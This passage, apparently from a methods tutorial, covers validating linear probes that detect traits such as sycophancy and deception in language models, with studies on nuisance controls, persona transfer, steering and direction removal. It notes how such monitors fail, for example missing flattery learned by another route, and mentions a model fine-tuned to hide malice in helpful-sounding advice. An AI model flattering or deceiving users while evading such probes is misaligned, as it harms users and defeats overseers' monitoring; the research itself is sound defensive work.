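This calculation assumes that the control is equally common with and without the trait in the training data. Now suppose 90 percent of the trait examples have the control and only 10 percent of the others do. The difference in means is then (2, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 2) = (2, 2.6). The table compares this probe with the two above and with LDA:

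| Probe | Weights | Response to trait (d) | Response to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, control in 90% and 10% of examples | (2, 2.6) | 2.01 | 1.59 |
| Difference in means, control equally common | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| LDA, control in half of each group | (2, 0.5) | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| Control direction removed | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 0.00 |

LDA does better than the difference in means because the control varies within each group. That raises the variance of the second entry from 1 to 2, and LDA gives noisier entries less weight. So adding friendly honest replies and cold sycophantic ones to the training data removes the correlation between friendliness and the trait, and also lets LDA treat friendliness as noise.

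The wrong probe would score higher on an ordinary test set. On fresh data with the same 90 and 10 percent split, the first probe has a d of 2.96, while the probe that ignores the control has a d of 2.00.

### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) starts with a counterexample. Let T be 1 when the target concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let N do the same for a control concept, which Klein calls a nuisance and which may be correlated with the target. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every text with the target above every text without it, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if N changes and T does not, only the second score changes. Klein then tested how far real probes differ in this way.

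Klein fitted 70 standard linear probes in each of four settings, for both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes covered seven layers and three families of estimator, including the difference in means and logistic regression. In the training data, the control concept appeared in 90 percent of positive examples and 10 percent of negative ones, as in the first row of the table above.

Klein measured nuisance sensitivity with pairs of texts that differed only in the control. Crowd workers had rewritten what restaurant reviews said about the food without changing the opinion of the service. A language model changed the gender of the person in a biography, or added or removed a negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or a first-person reference in a product review. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in score after such an edit, divided by the difference between the average scores of texts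 with and without the target. A value of 1 means that editing the control changes the score as much as changing the target would. In the two-dimensional example, nuisance sensitivity is 5.2/6.6 = 0.79 with the imbalanced training data and 2/5 = 0.40 with the balanced data.

The results for Qwen were:

| Target and control | Sensitivity among probes with equivalent AUROC | Probe with the best AUROC | Probe chosen using control labels |
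|---|---|---|---|
| Service sentiment; food sentiment | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Negative review; first person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Negative review; negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

In the second column, "equivalent" means that a statistical test placed the probe's AUROC within 0.01 of the best probe's. For occupation, 65 of the 70 probes met this standard, but their sensitivity to gender varied more than fourfold. Among competitive probes, AUROC did not predict sensitivity even roughly, and the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the settings.

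A strong response to the target did not help identify the selective probes either. When crowd workers changed the verdict on the service, every probe with near-best AUROC responded about as much as it should, at 0.84 to 1.19 of the full gap, but the same probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

After training on the imbalanced product reviews, probes were more sensitive to the first-person control than to the negation control, with median sensitivities of 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Yet negation is much more closely related to sentiment in ordinary reviews, where it appears in 64 percent of negative reviews and 30 percent of positive ones. First-person wording appears in 66 percent of negative reviews and 68 percent of positive ones. A probe can evidently pick up any control that is correlated with the target in its training set, even if the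 two are almost unrelated in ordinary text.

When Klein made the control equally common in both groups, average sensitivity fell to within 0.08 of zero in three settings. For food and service in Qwen, it remained between 0.02 and 0.28, and the directions for the two sentiments had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. For the difference in means, predictions of the remaining sensitivity from the measured directions had an average error of 0.11. The part of the sensitivity that disappears after balanced training came from the dataset, and the part that remains probably comes from how the model represents the concepts.

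Scores for individual texts can change even when the average change is near zero. In the balanced food setting, the median probe's average change was 0.07, but its average absolute change was 0.25, because edits raised some scores and lowered others. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, gave an average absolute change of 0.06, although they were also smaller than the crowd workers' rewrites. Researchers should therefore report the average absolute change as well as the signed average.

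For the last column of the table, Klein chose among standard probes and probes with the control direction erased, based on their AUROC for the target on examples that reverse the usual pairing, such as good service with bad food. This method needs labels for the control but no edited texts. It lowered sensitivity in every setting and both models, and reduced AUROC by at most 0.007 on average. It does not prove selectivity, since a score that measured only the control, with the sign reversed, would do perfectly on those examples.

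The edits are the weakest part of the evidence. Two judge models rejected many of them, which in the restaurant data raised the share that were correct by human labels from 83 to 94 percent. Other language models still rated 12 to 22 percent of the accepted negation edits as broken or as having changed the opinion or a fact. None of the targets is a personality trait. Most of the probes read activations averaged over the text, but Klein repeated the experiment at the last token in Qwen and found the same pattern, so there is little reason to think a single readout token avoids the problem.

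Trait datasets may well be more imbalanced than Klein's. When every sycophantic reply comes from a prompt asking for flattery, almost all of those replies will be friendly, an imbalance of more than 90 percent.

### Choosing the controls

A researcher can't test every concept, so the choice of controls should follow the ways in which the trait examples differ from the others. For a sycophancy probe, these are the obvious candidates:

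| Control | Example | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring trait | A friendly reply that corrects the user's mistake | The probe detects friendliness |
| Opposite trait | A reply that finds fault with good work | The probe detects any departure from neutral |
| Positive tone | An accurate summary of good news | The probe detects pleasant content |
| Style and length | A long, enthusiastic explanation of photosynthesis | The probe detects exclamation marks or length |
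| Trait vocabulary | An article about flattery at royal courts | The probe detects words associated with the trait |
| Trait in the user | A user who flatters the assistant and gets a plain answer | The probe doesn't separate the speakers |
| Wording of the inducing prompt | A prompt that mentions flattery in order to forbid it | The probe detects the instruction |

Each example of a control concept needs a partner that lacks only that concept. For instance, a summary of good news could be paired with an equally accurate summary of bad news. Without the partner, a high score could come from the topic or the format.

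When a control concept is the opposite of the trait, the probe should respond to it strongly in the negative direction, rather than near zero. A probe for calm, for example, should score anxious replies below neutral ones. If it scores both calm and anxious replies above neutral ones, it is responding to emotional content of any kind, which can easily happen when the trait-free group consists only of neutral replies.

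Style and format are worth including as control concepts even when they seem irrelevant to the trait. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces probe scores back to features, which are patterns inside the model that respond to particular kinds of text. One early feature, present in every trace for reasoning prompts, responds to phrases such as "formal or casual". According to the paper, it encodes the layout of multiple-choice questions, not their content. Two other features count towards truthfulness and against toxicity, and the paper's interpretation is that they respond to neutral, factual wording. A probe for calm could easily respond to the same wording, because calm replies tend to sound neutral.

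The same trait in the user is an especially important control at a token just before the reply, where the probe's score may still reflect the user's emotion. A researcher can test all four combinations of an angry or calm user with an angry or calm reply to measure how the score changes with each speaker's emotion while the other's is held fixed.

### Holding the vocabulary fixed

Texts that express a trait tend to use different words from texts that don't, so vocabulary is the hardest control to hold fixed. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried to create pairs of passages that differed only in whether they expressed a given concept (ambition, investigation, democracy or envy). They used 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each one, GPT-4o wrote two new passages with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without.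 In one pair, the passage with ambition is about a man who aims to reach a million followers this year, and the passage without it is about a woman who needs her followers to see something.

The researchers then used a second prompt to label every passage according to the concept's definition. They refined this prompt until its labels matched at least 90 percent of 360 or more human labels, and kept only pairs whose two passages had opposite labels. The number of examples left per concept ranged from 8,296 for "investigation" to 15,350 for "envy".

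Probes at the last token reached about 91 percent accuracy for ambition in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, but a probe on the average of the starting vectors h(0) reached 87 percent. Most of the accuracy was therefore available from the choice of words, without any of the model's processing. Shuffling the training labels had reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, but it would do the same to a probe that only recognises vocabulary.

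Abdelwahab and colleagues also ran the probes on 50 stories per concept, in which the concept appeared only in the two sentences that linked the paragraphs. The last-token scores rose in those sentences and fell afterwards. The researchers take this as evidence that the model does more than add up words. The result shows that the score follows the current passage, but a probe that detected words related to ambition in the last sentence or so would produce the same rise and fall.

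*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) controlled vocabulary more tightly in 200 pairs of sentences about moral and immoral acts. Both sentences in a pair have the same main verb, and neither may contain any of 47 strongly moral words, such as "murder" and "stole". In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, a judge accepts a gift to free either an innocent or a guilty prisoner.

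The stricter wording lowered probe accuracy substantially. In a simpler dataset, where one sentence had "betrayed" and the other "greeted", probes on a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model averaged 96 percent accuracy across layers. On the controlled pairs, they averaged 77 percent. The accuracy of a classifier given only which words occur also fell, from 86 to 63 percent, so much of the probes' original 96 percent could have come from single words.

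The pairs still differ by a word or two, and a probe could learn those words. Reblitz-Richardson therefore divided the pairs into four types by what changes the moral judgement, such as the motive or the person affected, then trained a probe on three types and tested it on the fourth. The fourth type shares almost none of the contrasting words with the other three. In the fully trained model, the probe averaged 84.8 percent, compared with 59.8 percent for the word-based classifier.

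This is good evidence that the probe does not depend on particular words, but weaker evidence that it detects the moral meaning of the whole sentence. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unpleasant words, and the model's starting vectors may already reflect that similarity, which a classifier based on word counts cannot use. A probe for unpleasant words could therefore transfer between some of the types. It would fail on the example of giving bread to a hungry stranger instead of a wealthy one, because the moral version contains the less pleasant word. The missing baseline is a probe on averaged starting vectors, like the one Abdelwahab and colleagues used, given the same test on a new type.

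For personality traits, dialogue offers another way to reduce the role of vocabulary, since people rarely name their own traits. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, extracted directions for 385 pairs of opposed traits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then scored quoted lines from 256 fictional characters not used for extraction. The lines contained almost no explicit trait words. For the typical character, the 385 scores correlated at 0.33 with human volunteers' ratings, and 95 percent of the correlations were positive.

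The agreement is modest, but recognising trait words can't explain it. For the few characters with negative correlations, Geng and colleagues found that the scores reflected how the character talks rather than the personality viewers know. Robin Hood's companion Little John, for example, speaks bluntly and scored as cold on the directions, although people rate him as warm. Researchers who want to measure disposition rather than manner of speaking should include such mismatches among their controls.

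### Removing a control direction

If a probe responds to a control, the researcher can rebalance the training data or remove the control direction from the weights. For several controls, the researcher first converts their directions into unit vectors q₁, q₂, … at right angles to one another, then computes

w′ = w − Σᵢ (w·qᵢ)qᵢ

The new weights do not respond to any of the estimated shifts. This is the calculation that turned (2, 1) into (2, 0). When the noise is correlated or unequal, a better choice is

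w = Σ⁻¹(δ − λΔc), where λ = (Δcᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) / (Δcᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δc)

This probe has the highest d of all the probes that do not respond to the control. In the two-dimensional example, λ is 0.5 and the result is again (2, 0).

The formula needs the control's shift, not the weights of a probe for the control. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used weights. They trained probes for five aspects of a person's conduct that affect blame, including intention and foreknowledge. From each probe's weights w they subtracted the part that the other four could reproduce,

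W(WᵀW + γI)⁻¹Wᵀw

where the columns of W are the other probes' weights and γ is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable. Yu and colleagues wanted distinct directions for steering, and this is a sensible way to reduce what the probes share. It doesn't guarantee that the intention probe ignores foreknowledge.

A trait probe can respond to a control even when its weights are at right angles to those of the control's probe. Suppose two activation entries each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the control shifts activations by (1, 0). The LDA probe for the control then has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). A trait probe with weights (0.8, 1) is at right angles to it, but the control still raises the trait probe's score by 0.8, which is a standardised response of 0.47.

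Even the correct formula gives a response of zero only for the estimated shift. The control may shift activations somewhat differently in new texts, so the researcher has to measure the response again. Klein fitted logistic regression with and without first erasing the control direction from the activations. Erasure lowered sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.07, with no meaningful change in AUROC.

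Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used removal to find out what a direction contains. They built directions for risk-taking in several ways, added them to four open models, and measured changes in the models' answers to risk and personality questionnaires and in their choices in two games. In the games, a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for growing rewards until a loss ends the round.

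Some directions came from task instructions, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible." Such a direction could represent large numbers as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore constructed twelve control directions for the wording of the task, quantities, response format and agreement with questionnaire items, and removed them all. The task-instruction directions kept only 32 percent of their effect on the games (95 percent confidence interval, 18 to 47 percent). Removing the quantity controls caused most of the loss. Directions built from the models' own choices in the card game kept 74 percent of their effect.

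On the questionnaires, the three kinds of direction that had an effect kept 64 to 66 percent of it after other directions were removed from them. The baseline for these losses was the loss from removing the same number of random directions, because removing any part of a vector can weaken its effect.

These experiments used the directions for steering, but a probe built from the task-instruction direction would have the same weakness. It might give a high score to a prompt asking for as many synonyms as possible. The twelve controls don't cover every shortcut, so some of the remaining effect could come from wording. But taking more risk in the card game means turning over more cards, so the quantity controls may have removed part of the intended behaviour along with the shortcut, as the researchers acknowledge.

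### When the trait and the control overlap by definition

Removal does the most damage when the control is part of what the trait means. Suppose calm shifts activations by (2, 1), and the absence of anxiety shifts them by (2, 0), with the same unit noise as before. Removing the absence-of-anxiety direction leaves w = (0, 1), and d for calm falls from 2.24 to 1.00. The new probe also measures only what distinguishes a calm reply from one that is merely not anxious, perhaps slow and measured phrasing, so an anxious reply with that phrasing would score as high as a calm one.

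Trying to write both mixed cases helps show whether two concepts are linked by definition. Friendly honest replies and cold sycophantic ones are easy to write, so friendliness and sycophancy do not overlap by definition. Nobody can write a reply that is both thoroughly calm and thoroughly anxious, so those concepts are linked by definition. Agreement is an intermediate case for a probe that defines sycophancy as agreeing regardless of correctness. Honest agreement is an excellent control because the probe should give it a low score, but sycophantic disagreement is impossible under that definition. The researcher should therefore add honest agreement to the trait-free group and leave the agreement direction in the probe's weights.

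Many traits overlap even though neither is part of the other's definition. *PERSONA* (2026) reports cosines of 0.75 between directions for "calm" and "dependable" and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless", and attributes them to stereotypes in the model's training text. With equal, independent noise, removing a direction that has cosine c with a difference-in-means probe multiplies the probe's d by √(1 − c²). Removing "dependable" would reduce a calm probe's d by about a third, even though it is easy to describe someone who is calm but unreliable.

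Geng and colleagues' results suggest that such overlap is normal and largely matches human judgement. They compared the similarities between their 385 trait directions with the correlations between the same traits in 77 million human ratings of fictional characters. The two sets of relationships correlated at 0.77, or 0.71 without near-synonyms. Two broad components, roughly competence and warmth, accounted for 59 percent of the variance in the directions. Balancing one dataset is unlikely to remove this overlap, because it reflects how people describe one another.

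Overlap can look much smaller at the level of individual neurons. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) looked for neurons that respond selectively to each of the Big Five personality traits. The sets for different traits overlapped far less than random sets would. But they chose neurons by how well each separated one trait's questionnaire items from those of the other four, which favours separate sets. Forcing these neurons to high or low values often moved the model's choice of trait label to the intended trait, but sometimes to an unintended one.

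Removing several related traits at once is riskier than removing any one of them. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people kept an average of 72 percent of their effect on questionnaires when one other group of self-report directions was removed. When all the other groups were removed, they kept 7 percent, with a confidence interval that included zero. With a long list of neighbouring traits, it is safer to use them all as tests and remove only those that cause false alarms and for which mixed cases can be written.

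## Evidence from new contexts and interventions

A sycophancy probe whose scores don't depend on friendliness, length or vocabulary can still fail when the model plays a gruff mechanic, if all the probe's training and test replies came from the default assistant. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on labelled conversations in new contexts. Even a probe that works for every character may read a direction that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, so researchers also need to change the activations along that direction and see whether the behaviour changes.

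### When the model plays another persona

A chat model's persona is the character it adopts. The default is a helpful assistant, but a prompt or further training can replace it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted vectors for the same traits, such as assertiveness, under different prompted personas, and reports that the vectors depend materially on the persona. Differences between the vectors corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and how steering changed behaviour. The paper concludes that probes may work less well as a model moves away from the default assistant, which is when monitoring matters most. The abstract does not quantify this loss.

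*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* seems to support the opposite conclusion. The experimenters had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They used the choices to calculate a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more the model prefers the task. They trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the token that ends the user's message. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

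Next, they prompted Gemma to play six other characters: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil man who enjoys cruelty. Each persona made its own choices and so had its own utilities. If the probe only predicted what the assistant would like, its scores should have about the same correlation with a persona's utilities as the assistant's own utilities do. This baseline was −0.15 for the evil persona, but the probe reached +0.24. The experimenters also trained a probe on each of the other personas. All 42 combinations of a training persona with a different test persona beat the baseline, with an average correlation of about 0.44.

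The probe also responded to much smaller changes. The experimenters wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt and varied one sentence so that the character either loved or disliked a topic. In 36 of 40 comparisons between these versions in Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50.

### Do traits and preferences differ, or the tests?

Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper counts as success. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for 6 percent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, and 0.44 for 19 percent, whereas the assistant's probe accounts for 75 percent of the variation in the assistant's own utilities. So the preference probe also degrades badly under a new persona. It transfers in the sense that it beats a baseline, which is evidence about how the model works but not enough for a monitor. A probe trained on one non-default persona and tested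 on another still made predictions that correlated more strongly with the training persona's utilities (0.67 on average) than with the test persona's (0.43).

Some transfer occurred between the seven personas' preference probes, even though their weights had an average cosine of only 0.09. Ying and colleagues' work on cosine similarity gives a good reason not to conclude from that figure alone that each persona has its own representation of preference. For traits, however, the evidence includes differences in the probes' efficacy as well as in their vectors.

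A probe whose readings shift with the persona's point of view may be valid for preferences but not for traits. In Gemma, the preference probe scored true statements above false ones, with a d of 1.9. Under a prompt that made the model a compulsive liar, d was −1.84. This reversal is correct for a preference probe if the liar prefers falsehoods, but it would be an error in a truthfulness probe, because a statement's truth does not depend on who says it. Traits are more like truth in this respect. A reply that endorses a false claim to please the user is sycophantic whether a mechanic or a mathematician gives it, so its sycophancy score should stay the same.

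To see what has gone wrong under a new persona, a researcher can compare the original probe with one refitted on that persona's replies, testing both on new questions:

| Persona (invented AUROCs) | Probe from the default assistant | Probe refitted on this persona |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cheerful coach | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gruff mechanic | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Satirist | 0.61 | 0.64 |

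Sycophancy is still readable for the mechanic, but along a different direction. Even a new probe barely works for the satirist, either because sycophancy is hard to read linearly there or because the judge mislabelled mock flattery as sycophancy. More training data would not fix bad labels.

Adding the mechanic's replies to the training set would probably help. In the preference experiments, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71, with the total number of tasks held at 2,000. A probe's accuracy on its own persona did not indicate how well it would transfer. The slacker's probe predicted its own persona best but transferred worst, while the contrarian's predicted its own persona worst but transferred best.

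Probes transfer less reliably to personas created by further training. A preference probe from the original Llama 3.1 8B beat the baseline on all eleven fine-tuned characters tested, including one trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice. But when the experimenters fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe worked well in its own version of the model, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71. The two experiments differ in model, size and training data, so it is unclear why the results differ.

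The "evil" vector that Zeng and colleagues took from a fine-tuned model steered the original model, but a vector can steer a model without accurately measuring the trait. Anyone who fine-tunes a model should retest its trait probes.

### Probes in persona coordinates

If probes fail in new contexts because they pick up quirks of their training data, restricting their input might help. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried this for deception and sycophancy in Llama 3.2-3B, and repeated the work on Llama 3-8B. For sycophancy, they had the model answer the same twelve questions as each of eleven personas: five sycophantic ones (such as a yes-man and a flatterer), five others (such as a critic and a blunt adviser), and the default assistant. They averaged the activations over each persona's replies to get one vector per persona, then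 found the three directions along which these vectors varied most.

To train a probe on a dataset, they projected each reply's activation onto the three directions and fitted a logistic regression to those three numbers instead of the full activation. Across five datasets for each behaviour, this improved AUROC for most pairs of different training and test datasets. It lowered some scores when the training and test data came from the same dataset, as expected if the full activations contain useful details specific to a dataset.

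A probe with three weights can also overfit much less than one with thousands, whatever the three directions are. A fair test therefore needs to compare the chosen directions with three random ones and with the dataset's own three main directions. Mahadik and Skapars ran these comparisons for a combined deception and sycophancy axis.

The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Persona coordinates improved transfer between the clusters. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters reflect distinct persona states in the model or result from how the two built the axis. The axis seems unlikely to have created the clusters, because they also appear with probes on the full activations. But the datasets may differ in format or in what their makers called sycophancy, which could also explain the clusters. The test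 sets are small, at 22 to 40 examples. With 11 examples in each class, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.1, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single pair.

A trait probe's good result on one sycophancy dataset is weak evidence that it will work on another. If a probe detects praise of weak work but misses endorsement of false claims, the researcher can train it on both or use two separately named probes.

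Persona coordinates may also leave out part of a trait. The method comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which found a direction for how strongly a model is in its default assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* also says that assuming a single linear direction for this persona is likely flawed. Mahadik and Skapars averaged activations over whole replies, so their results also need checking at a single readout token.

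### Steering as a test of sufficiency

Steering replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the size of the push. If replies become more sycophantic, pushing along v is sufficient to change the behaviour. This doesn't yet show that the model normally relies on v. Suppose sycophantic replies score 2 points higher than honest ones on average, but steering changes behaviour only when it moves the score by 20. The model is then reacting to activations far outside their usual range, and many directions might have some effect there.

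Random directions are therefore an essential control. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* steered three models towards "unknown", a direction for questions they could not answer. Among wrong answers to questions that a model had answered correctly in at least one of five other attempts, steering corrected 11, 3 and 3 percent in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. A random direction that disturbed the model equally corrected 6, 6 and 9 percent, so these corrections don't by themselves show that steering recovered knowledge. The effect on refusals to guess was more convincing. Where the models had been wrong and inconsistent, steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for the random direction.

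The preference vector passed this kind of test in Gemma. The experimenters added it at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at the tokens describing the other. Changing the strength of this intervention from −6 to +6 percent of the average activation norm raised the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no effect. Under the six persona prompts, the same vector raised the probability from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average.

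The same steering method had no comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B, although the probe predicted preferences better there than in Gemma. The experimenters suggest that steering at one layer may work differently in Qwen because its architecture sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a direction.

An intervention also has to succeed at the token and layer that the probe reads. In Gemma, steering worked best at layer 23 and on the task descriptions, while the probe generalised best at layer 32 and read the token that ends the message. In a separate experiment, replacing the activations at that token affected the choice, mainly in the middle layers. For a trait probe that reads the colon before the reply, the most relevant intervention is at that colon, in the same layer as the probe.

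### Good detection with weak steering

Steering along directions that detected the Big Five personality traits well had little effect on ordinary text in one study. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, with a short explanation for every answer. The answers gave each character scores for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. The explanations described the character without naming it. The researchers then recorded the model's activations as it answered ten general questions in line with each description.

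For each trait and layer, a linear regression predicted the trait score from the average activations of all characters with that score. Ten items with five possible answers each allow at most 41 different scores, so the regression fitted thousands of weights to at most 41 averages, and even a perfect fit would mean little. Better evidence comes from a new test, in which the prompt described a personality with a single adjective. At the last token of the prompt, the learned directions cleanly separated adjectives for the high end of each trait from those for the low end, best in the middle to late layers. The format differed from the training data, but the prompt still contained the trait word, so the directions may have detected the instruction rather than a disposition in the model's replies.

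To test steering, Frising and Balcells asked the model to pick the five statements that fitted it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. A direction fitted to the average over the prompt shifted the choices steadily from one extreme to the other. The directions fitted to the last token had separated the adjectives well but did not steer reliably. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength.

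Steering hardly changed the replies to open-ended questions. Frising and Balcells judged this by reading the replies, without scoring them, and some of the questions, such as one about the primary colours, leave little room for personality. They also note that a question's setting, such as customer support, may override the vector, as the character description did. These interventions were therefore weak in ordinary text, but the model may still have usable directions for the Big Five.

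Other work has had more success with the same general method. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), steering with a persona vector changes the trait steadily as the steering strength increases. *The Steerable Self* found that adding a vector in small Llama models raised a judge's ratings of Big Five traits by about 25 percent at the best layer, but steering with a probe's weights was unreliable.

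### The best probe is rarely the best steering direction

A probe's weights can steer badly because some of them only cancel noise, like the second weight in the earlier example with correlated noise. There, the trait shifts activations along (1, 0), but the LDA weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). Adding a vector of length 1 along these weights moves the activation by 0.78 along the trait direction and by 0.62 in the second entry, which the trait doesn't affect. With thousands of entries, the movement unrelated to the trait can be much larger.

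*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measured this with a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

This is the earlier shrinkage formula in another form, with LDA at small λ, the difference in means at large λ, and γ = 0.5 at λ = τ. To stop a direction from winning simply by disturbing the model more, the researchers compared all directions at a strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They used LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, and read activations at the last token:

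| Measure, range over three models | Best probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on new examples | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Steering effect for truthfulness, relative to difference in means | 0.21 to 0.64 | 1 |
| Steering effect for sentiment, relative to difference in means | 0.99 to 1.11 | 1 |

The best probes were near λ = τ, while the best steering directions were between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the difference in means. The best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent better than the difference in means. When the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering, that gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, so it is less certain than the general pattern.

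Neither concept is a personality trait, but the geometry applies to any concept with correlated noise. A researcher who wants to know whether a model uses a trait should therefore steer along δ, even if the probe's weights come from LDA or logistic regression. Steering only along the weights could make a direction look unused because most of the intervention went into other directions.

### Removal as a test of necessity

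The opposite intervention removes a direction. If û is a unit vector,

h′ = h − (h·û)û

leaves no component along û. Researchers often read a large drop in the behaviour as evidence that the model needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both readings assume that removal has made the information unavailable.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-entry example to show that removing a probe's direction can leave the information in place. Suppose the activation stores the same yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. Removing the probe's direction gives (0, y). The original probe no longer works, but one fitted to the new activations reads y perfectly from the second entry. Performance collapses if the model's later layers use the first entry, even though y is still present, and stays the same if they use the second, even though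 the model depends on y.

Jiang found both patterns in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In a transformer on the bracket task, removing the probe's direction lowered task accuracy by close to a third, but a refitted probe was as accurate as before, at 1.000. In another kind of model, trained to track whether a running count was odd or even, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after refitting. In 58 of 60 runs, removing one direction left probe accuracy within 0.02 of its original value.

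Jiang made the information unavailable to linear probes by removing one probe direction after another, refitting each time, until no linear probe beat chance. Deleting enough of an activation damages any model, so the result needs to be compared with removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, the repeated removal reduced relative task accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. In one case, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by 0.02 percent, but removing the whole set eliminated almost all of it. The method still leaves information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

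For a trait that is either present or absent, removing δ is a better start than removing the probe's weights. After δ is removed, the two groups have the same mean activation, so any linear probe gives them the same mean score. In Jiang's example δ is (1, 1), and removing it deletes both copies of y. In the example with correlated noise, removing the LDA weights leaves a refitted probe with a d of 0.47, while removing δ leaves it with 0. The means match exactly only for the texts used to calculate δ. The trait may shift the activations of other texts in a somewhat different direction, so the researcher should still refit a probe on the altered activations and test it on new examples.

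If information is removed at only one readout token, later layers can recover the trait by attending to other tokens, where the text that expressed it is still intact. If behaviour doesn't change, the researcher should repeat the removal at all tokens and in later layers. Removing many directions can remove too much, because a set that contains everything about sycophancy may also contain most of what the model encodes about friendliness. A drop in flattery could then come from the loss of friendliness, so the researcher should also refit the probes for the control concepts. *The Steerable Self* found that removing directions had no reliable effect on Big Five traits, but this alone doesn't show that the models don't use those directions.

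### Must a readout be causal?

A trait probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads. The preference probe in Qwen predicted choices at 0.94 but had no steering effect. The best truthfulness probes cancelled noise, which made them good at reading but poor at steering. Requiring a probe's weights to steer would reject some of the most accurate probes, with no benefit to anyone who only wants to measure the trait.

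A probe may be unreliable in new settings because its score may be tied to the trait only by a correlation in the training texts. Suppose a model usually represents the user as pleased when it gives sycophantic replies, but no later layer uses this representation to produce flattery. A probe can still read sycophancy from it. If further training then makes the model flatter users by another route, the representation need not change with the behaviour, and the score could stay low while flattery increases. A direction that helps to produce the behaviour is more likely to change with it.

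The preference experiments offer some support for each side. In Qwen, where the direction had no steering effect, the probe failed completely on the fine-tuned sadist. But this is one model and one kind of fine-tuning, and a steering method the experimenters didn't try might have had an effect. The Gemma results show that a direction can have causal influence without giving an accurate reading. Steering with it controlled the evil persona's choices almost perfectly, but the probe's correlation with that persona's preferences was only 0.24.

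Testing the probe in a new context is more informative than any intervention if a researcher can sample and label examples from that context. Causal evidence from interventions is more useful when the probe has to work in conditions nobody can label in advance, such as after a future round of training, though it can't replace a new test once that training is done. Causal evidence is also necessary for the stronger claim that a model flatters its users because of the representation the probe measures.

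## Setting the standard for accepting a probe

By this stage the researcher has an AUROC for the trait, scores on random labels, responses to a list of control concepts and perhaps some results for new personas. Someone still has to decide whether these numbers are good enough to use the probe. There are four main ways to set the standard:

| Standard | Example | What justifies it | What is arbitrary |
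|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap | Accuracy at least 0.10 above the control | Anyone can fix it before seeing the results | The size of the gap |
| Permutation null | A better score than 95 percent of shuffled labellings give | A known risk of accepting a useless probe | The 5 percent level and the way of shuffling |
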